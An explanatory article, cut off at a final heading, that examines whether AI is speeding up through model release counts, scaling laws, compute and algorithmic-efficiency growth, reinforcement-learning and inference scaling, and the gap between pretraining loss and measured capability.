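# Is AI speeding up? Scaling laws, model release cycles, company revenue and business adoption

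## What does it mean to say that AI is speeding up?

Large artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data to write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have released new ones more often, reached revenue milestones in record time and won business customers quickly. Journalists, investors and researchers often summarize all of this by saying that AI is speeding up. This can refer to several quantities, and a quantity can grow very fast without speeding up.

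### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available when it comes out. Last year's frontier models drop out of the category as better ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, uses a more exact test for membership. In *Our mission*, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. When progress is fast, today's best model is further ahead of the best from a year ago, so more developers' models fall between the two and qualify. A count of frontier releases under this definition could therefore rise even if every company kept releasing models at the same rate.

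Developers make these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment throughout a huge body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, which researchers call the loss. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power.

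Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable product. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, points out that programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning especially well because a computer can check the results.

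The system card (a technical and safety document) that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 describes the same order. Anthropic pretrained the model on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models had generated, then used post-training and fine-tuning to make it an assistant that behaves as the company intends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, although larger pretraining runs still help. A count of releases can therefore include models that a developer improved and issued under a new number without repeating the pretraining.

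OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dominate the market in late 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) said in August that the two companies seemed to make up most of the frontier AI market by revenue. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a third major developer. Others include xAI (the maker of Grok, acquired by SpaceX), Meta, the French company Mistral, and many Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

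### Four quantities that people run together

The release interval, the time between one model release and the next, depends heavily on whose releases one counts. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) ("A new flagship every six days on average"), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese companies shortened the interval to about six days. "Flagship" is the outlet's own label, and a stricter definition would give longer intervals.

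A release is also a business decision. If a company releases twice as many models a year but each improves on the last by half as much, the pace of improvement has not changed. Outside events can lengthen the intervals between releases. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, by the technology writer Siegler (2026), described what looked like a pause at the frontier. The White House was then planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and such vetting delays products regardless of what developers can build.

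Revenue depends on both prices and usage, which can move in opposite directions. According to 新智元, OpenAI halved its prices with two new models on 22 September 2026, and on the same day Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% below its predecessor. A customer who did the same amount of work with the better model would have brought in less revenue.

Revenue growth also reflects both technical progress and diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses. You and Bye argue that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing models.

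The spread of AI use is a separate quantity, which researchers usually express as an adoption rate, the share of firms, workers or people who use AI by some stated definition. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more in February 2026. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate probably remained below 10%. Unlike revenue, an adoption rate cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, however quickly the models improve. A country at 60%, for example, cannot double its rate.

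People often use the other three quantities as proxies for capability, meaning what the models can do. Capability is also the hardest of the four to measure. One measure that recurs in the debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Another is the time horizon, developed by the non-profit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

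The four quantities influence one another. Better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for the computing power that goes into the next models. They therefore tend to rise together, but one can speed up while another slows.

### Exponential growth, doubling time and acceleration

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The usual way to state the pace is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. To convert a doubling time in months into growth over a year, count how many doublings fit into 12 months:

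annual factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for the time horizon of frontier models between 2019 and 2025, which works out at about 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also written for METR, gives a newer estimate of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

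| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 40 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| 6 months | 4 times | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months |

Comparing annual growth factors can mislead. Going from 3.3-fold to tenfold growth a year shortens the doubling time from about seven months to 3.6, so doublings come about 1.9 times as often, even though the annual factor triples. Growing exactly twice as fast means halving the doubling time, which squares the annual factor, so a quantity that used to triple each year would grow ninefold.

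Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. Exponential growth with a constant doubling time is not acceleration in this sense, but it can easily look like it because each increase of a fixed size takes less time than the last. A company whose revenue triples every year takes 12 months to grow from $1 billion to $3 billion, another 12 to reach $9 billion, and then about four (12 × log(13/9) / log(3)) to reach $13 billion. It adds that last $4 billion in a third of the time it took to add $2 billion in the first year, even though its growth rate has not changed.

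The illusion also works in the other direction. Suppose the same company, having reached $9 billion, only doubles the next year. It adds $9 billion, up from $6 billion the year before, so a chart of yearly gains shows a new record even though the growth rate has fallen from 200% to 100%.

Press coverage often blurs the distinction. A February 2026 story on the website of the British radio station Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), described METR's exponential trend as "a doubling in growth". In an exponential trend, the quantity doubles at regular intervals while its growth rate stays constant. A doubling of the growth rate would be a large acceleration. The story also described a seven-month doubling in the length of software tasks AI can complete as AI getting "twice as good", which is a much broader claim.

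Researchers separate the two cases by plotting the data on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so every exponential curve looks flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the end, wherever it ends. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and acceleration makes the line bend upward.

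OpenAI's pretraining loss has a recent bend of this kind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The figures measure how badly each model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is a logarithm, so a straight line means that perplexity improves by a constant percentage each year. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The second rate covers less than a year, and all the data come from one company's models tested on its own code, so the size of the change is much less certain than its direction.

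A trend may bend upward once or keep bending, and forecasts depend a good deal on which. After a single bend the line is straight again, only steeper. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this point about the ECI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at different times; the frontier as a whole did not double its speed twice and reach four times the original pace. If acceleration continues, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Epoch AI tested eight curves against the capability data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Over a short stretch of noisy data, several of these curves can fit about equally well.

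Capability is also harder to measure than dollars or days, because nobody knows the right scale for it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the ECI with IQ, since in both the size of a one-point step follows from modelling assumptions. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index began and scores 150 now only because Epoch AI changed the units, so a percentage rise in the ECI is meaningless. Acceleration in the ECI can only mean an increase in the number of points gained per year.

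The time horizon does have a true zero, but measuring progress directly in minutes gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis observes that on a linear axis, this one step is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis regards the familiar charts of the ECI and the time horizon as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, where progress looks like a nearly straight line on the ECI chart and explosive growth on the time horizon chart.

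Using a logarithmic scale does not fully settle whether AI is speeding up either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. A model series that improved at a steady rate would appear to speed up on the chart as it passed through the easier range.

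### Why the pace matters

Almost any plan that involves AI assumes some rate of progress. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person one working day, and a forecaster wants to know when its successors will manage tasks that take a working month. Task length would have to grow by a factor of about 21, or 4.4 doublings, which would take 31 months at the older METR rate and 16 at the newer one. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment on the expectation that more computing power will keep paying off, while Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so regulating early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public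 exposed. Many proposed rules apply only to frontier models, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses whether to define these by technical inputs, measured capability or other features. If a definition uses a fixed number, faster progress makes it outdated sooner.

Safety testing also depends on the pace of AI progress, and a measured rate of progress triggers at least one safety rule. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which AI that automates AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this danger. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities must advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI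 must be a plausible cause of the difference. In July 2026 Anthropic reported no such sustained doubling. By early November the company was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, after reading an outside assessment by METR colleagues, thought it already had.

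## What do scaling laws say about how fast models improve?

Scaling-law formulas include only size, data and computing power, not time, so they can't show how fast AI will improve on their own. People often cite them as evidence that AI will keep improving at a certain speed, but that conclusion also depends on assumptions about how quickly developers add computing power and improve their methods.

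### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A model reads text as a series of tokens (words or word fragments) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss in these formulas is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that did come next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22.

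In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and found that the loss followed power laws. This meant, for example, that each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the loss by the same proportion, about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, developers should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data.

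Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and came to different advice: size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and much less data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Their formula for the loss L is:

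L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^a is the penalty that a finite model adds to the loss, and B/D^b is the penalty for finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

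To see what extra compute achieves, suppose a developer wants to shrink both penalties by a factor X. The model must then grow by a factor of X^(1/a) and the data by X^(1/b). Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, since the model processes every token with all its parameters, so it must grow by X^(1/a + 1/b). Turning this around gives the reduction that a developer gets from a given increase in compute, if the starting split between size and data was the best one:

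reducible loss (L − E) is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b))

Here C is training compute. With the published exponents, ab/(a+b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Using ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute.

Cutting the reducible loss by 30% lowers the total loss by much less. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.93, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total to about 1.86, a fall of less than 4%.

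Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's split because it accounts only for training compute. A smaller model trained on more data uses less compute each time someone runs it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are "overtrained" by up to 100 times the Chinchilla optimum, which saves compute during reinforcement learning and deployment. These models have a higher loss than the optimal split would achieve with the same training compute.

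### Turning a scaling law into a pace

Scaling laws predict how far loss falls as the inputs to training grow, but not how quickly those inputs grow. If every developer stopped both buying chips and looking for better methods, the laws would remain true but the loss would stop falling. Predicting when models will reach a given loss therefore requires growth rates for two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same result with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

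Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it has grown by g^t. Define a new generation of models as a k-fold step in effective compute. The next generation is due when g^t = k, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the interval in years:

interval = ln k / ln g

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows by a factor of g = 24 a year, and a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln 24 = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. If efficiency only triples each year, g is 12 and a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. In both cases, the interval between generations stays constant, so there is no acceleration.

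Faster growth in effective compute shortens the interval between releases, but only logarithmically. As with doubling times, halving the interval while keeping the same gain per release requires squaring the yearly growth factor, from 24 to 576 in the first example. It is much easier to shorten the interval by releasing models after smaller gains. Releasing a model after every threefold gain instead of every tenfold gain cuts the interval from 8.7 months to 4.1, even though effective compute grows at the same rate.

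The derivation also assumes that a model is ready as soon as the compute for it exists, but developers also have to prepare the data, train the model and test it. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer. A developer that trains and tests one model at a time cannot release new generations more often than once per cycle. If several projects overlap, a long cycle delays every model but need not lengthen the gaps between them. Cutting two months from testing then brings the next release forward by two months, but the gaps between later releases stay the same.

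### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known run on its list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a figure of about fourfold a year over the last decade for the largest runs in machine learning. It attributes this growth to yearly increases of about 1.5-fold in compute per dollar and about 2.5-fold in hardware spending.

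Chip sales have recently grown more slowly than that. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip drove a surge. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

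The biggest sites and the leading companies have expanded faster than the market as a whole. Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, so it is an imperfect guide to the size of training runs.

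These rates can differ for a while, but not indefinitely. If the largest run grows fourfold a year while the world's new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips must rise by 60% a year. Developers can manage this by concentrating chips in fewer hands, moving them from other uses or training for longer, but each of these has limits. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept improving sixfold, a tenfold step would take 10.2 months instead of 8.7.

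### How fast methods are improving

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than chip sales. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related each model's capability on it to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, k (not the step size above) is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's open Llama models, because the models in each family shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

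The estimate depends heavily on k. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The first two Llama families imply efficiency gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1, which has a lower k, implies about twentyfold. Across all three families, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

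Their figures are consistent with the compute estimates. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better methods would account for 0.297 of that. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The remaining 0.25 units a year therefore correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range. On these figures, slightly more than half of the progress would have continued if training compute had been held constant.

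| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Interval for a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | none | 4 times | 20 months |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 14 months |
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 11 months |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times | 10 months |
| 4 times | 6 times | 24 times | 8.7 months |
| 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 8.1 months |
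| 4 times | 50 times | 200 times | 5.2 months |

Depending on the efficiency estimate alone, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes between about five and 20 months. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assumed that efficiency triples each year. They multiplied this by the two hardware factors (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25) and rounded down to tenfold growth a year, or one generation every 12 months.

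There may be no single yearly figure, because the proportion of compute a better method saves may depend on scale. Ho and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, and they lacked the data to test this. Patel and Han measured efficiency gains at a much smaller scale, with training runs of up to 10^19 operations. They paired the best public training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold.

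Both estimates could be right despite the gap. Patel and Han studied only pretraining with public methods, and they argue that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. At greater scale, older designs become unstable or run out of memory. Experiments with small models largely miss that benefit. They may also exaggerate the value of clean data, since a large model has spare capacity for poorer data.

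Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which involves many experiments besides the final training run.

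Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 paper, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10^26 operations"). If so, efficiency estimates based on outsiders' guesses about compute are probably too low for Anthropic's models. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

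The disclosure covers most of Anthropic's models but may leave out the largest. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's most capable models could still have exceeded 10^26. Without a figure for each model, nobody outside the company can calculate its yearly gain in efficiency.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

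The Chinchilla formula covers pretraining only. Reinforcement learning has no single loss on ordinary text to minimize, so researchers usually track the share of held-out problems that the model solves, called the pass rate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on finding out how this rate grows with compute. An S-shaped curve fitted their results more reliably than a power law. With the symbols renamed to avoid a clash with Chinchilla's, it is:

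R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, R0 is the rate before it, and Rmax is the ceiling the method approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, increasing compute tenfold from Cmid takes the model from 50% to 91% of its total gain. Another tenfold increase takes it to 99%, which adds about a fifth as much as the first.

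The contrast with pretraining arises partly because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. But Khatri and colleagues found ceilings well below 100%, and these differed between methods. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while other changes mostly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. A method that looked better in a short run could therefore end up worse in a long one, and a developer whose model had stopped improving could make further progress by changing the method rather than adding compute.

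In their longest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000 hours. Such a prediction is useful for planning, but it covers only one doubling of compute, on a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived similar curves from a simplified mathematical model and tested them on two open models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. The extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding. Nobody has yet shown that a scaling law for reinforcement learning holds over as many orders of magnitude as the pretraining laws do.

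Compute for reinforcement learning could also grow unusually fast at first because it started small. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it trained R1-Zero. At that ratio, a developer can multiply reinforcement learning compute by ten while raising total compute by about a third. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total. A burst of progress from reinforcement learning could therefore end even if total compute kept growing at the same rate.

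### Using more compute for each answer

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model use more compute on each question, which is called inference scaling. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose among them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute it used to answer. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds a similar number of percentage points, until the score nears its maximum.

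If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, this chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. More attempts help in practice only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the correct one.

Extra attempts help less on real benchmarks than they would if every problem were equally hard. On a planning task called BoxNet, one of the base models that Cheng and colleagues tested solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If it had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, 1,024 attempts would have solved almost all of them, so its chance on most problems must have been far lower. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model solved 9.9% on a single attempt and 51% within 1,024.

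On mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning more often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Training had concentrated the model on fewer strategies. Part of the gain in such cases is a saving in inference, because the trained model finds in one attempt an answer that the base model would have needed many attempts to find.

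Training and inference compute affect the pace of progress differently, mainly because developers pay for training once per model but for inference with every answer. They can therefore raise a model's score on the day of release by giving it a larger inference budget, without waiting for a new generation. The cost of a given level of performance then falls quickly, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year according to Epoch AI's estimate, depending on the level. An expensive demonstration can therefore become an ordinary product within a year or two.

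### Why a lower loss does not translate simply into ability

OpenAI and Anthropic both published histories of their pretraining loss in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in predicting text as the key to understanding AI's advances, so his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed the loss as a shared measure for the industry. The published figures also show how far the loss can diverge from what models can do.

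OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives further examples from Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Anthropic obtained these scores under varying test conditions, so small differences mean little, but the varying conditions are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

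The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Someone judging AI progress by loss alone would have seen almost none during a period when models improved rapidly.

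In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss fell at an estimated four to ten times its earlier rate, but capability indices did not speed up even fourfold. METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). A model with better pretraining might then gain less from long reasoning than its loss would suggest.

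gw argues that the loss fell suddenly because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, pretraining research itself may not have become seven times as fast. At 24-fold growth a year, the interval formula gives a 576-fold increase in effective compute over two years, or nearly three tenfold generations arriving almost at once. Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against training compute, which would help to distinguish a backlog from faster research, but OpenAI plotted its losses against dates.

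The measurements also have weaknesses. A loss depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed how its models do this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. Anthropic tested on different text, so nobody can compare the two companies' losses directly.

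Even if the loss were measured perfectly, a small improvement in it could make a large practical difference at some levels of loss and almost none at others. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which matter little to whether a model can complete a difficult task. Success at long tasks is also very sensitive to the reliability of each step. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

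Scaling laws don't settle whether ability improves steadily or accelerates when effective compute grows at a steady rate. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, tenfold growth a year yields one step a year. Genewein and colleagues note that if ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially.

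## Are new frontier models really coming out more often?

Frontier models come out more often than they did in 2023 by every published count, but the size of the increase varies between counts. Each of the three main developers now releases a large numbered generation, such as GPT-5 or GPT-6, about once a year. Most of the extra releases are smaller updates between those generations.

### What the counts include

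The asset manager ARK Invest pooled the releases of five US labs and found that the median gap between consecutive releases was 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 in early 2026. ARK sells funds built around fast-growing technologies.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives a much broader count, which an AI search tool compiled automatically from a public release tracker. It covers 223 language models that ten labs released between June 2018 and July 2026, excluding fine-tuned versions and models for images, sound or video. The yearly total rose from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Another 55 came out in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 94 a year. The total grew by 162% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and at that rate would grow by about 12% in 2026. The tool's output includes a warning that its extraction may contain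 errors, but small errors would not hide a slowdown of that size.

The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, also found a plateau, though at a much higher level, with major labs releasing about 20 models a month since November 2025. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted only flagship models from seven labs and found that the gaps between releases were still shrinking quickly in 2026.

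| Count | What it measures | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK | Median gap, five US labs | 37.5 days | 13.5 days | 17 days | 11 days (early 2026) |
| Segreto | Average gap, flagships from seven labs | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days (first half) |
| Keenable | Average gap, all listed models from ten labs | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days (to July) |

The counts even differ on when the main speed-up happened, with ARK and Keenable putting it in 2024 and Segreto in 2025. Some of the difference arises because one count uses medians and the others use averages. Releases often bunch together, which produces many short gaps and a few long ones, so the median gap is shorter than the average. If releases came at random times with an average gap of 36 days, the median gap would be about 25.

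Model releases can be very tightly bunched. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists models released between 8 and 16 July 2026: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Counting only that July's releases would make the industry look much faster than counting the whole summer's.

### Pooling makes the gaps look shorter

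All three counts pool several companies, and a pooled gap shrinks when more companies join, even if none of them works any faster. If every lab releases a model at the same regular interval and the labs' dates are evenly staggered, then:

pooled gap = interval for each lab / number of labs

If five labs each release a model every 180 days, a new model comes out every 36 days on average. With ten such labs, the average gap falls to 18 days. The gap halves because there are twice as many labs, but someone who saw only the combined figures would conclude that AI development had doubled its speed.

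The number of competitors at the frontier has grown. Artificial Analysis, which combines its model test results into an index, found that six labs had a model scoring above 50 in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. Keeping the list of labs fixed, as ARK did, solves only part of the problem, because a lab can be on the list for years in which it released little or nothing. For instance, xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, so it could add almost nothing to a count for that year.

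In June, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted releases separately for five labs, including new flagship models and major version changes but not minor updates. Over the preceding four quarters, it counted six releases from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concluded that these two labs were accelerating and the other three were not.

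The finding for Anthropic and OpenAI is more convincing than for the other three. SwiftAlerts describes a sprint by Google in the second quarter of 2026, after a flat 2025. It also says Meta had not shipped a frontier model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from 8 April 2026, with a capability score of 154.6, close to the 155.1 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each company releases so few models that adding or removing one changes a rate of five a year by 20%, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a release. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, the updates that change only the number after the decimal point, yet it counts GPT-5.5.

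SwiftAlerts also cautions that a faster schedule alone does not show what caused it. The cause could be AI tools that help build the next model, but it could also be more money, better management or simply a decision to ship more often.

### Generations and point releases

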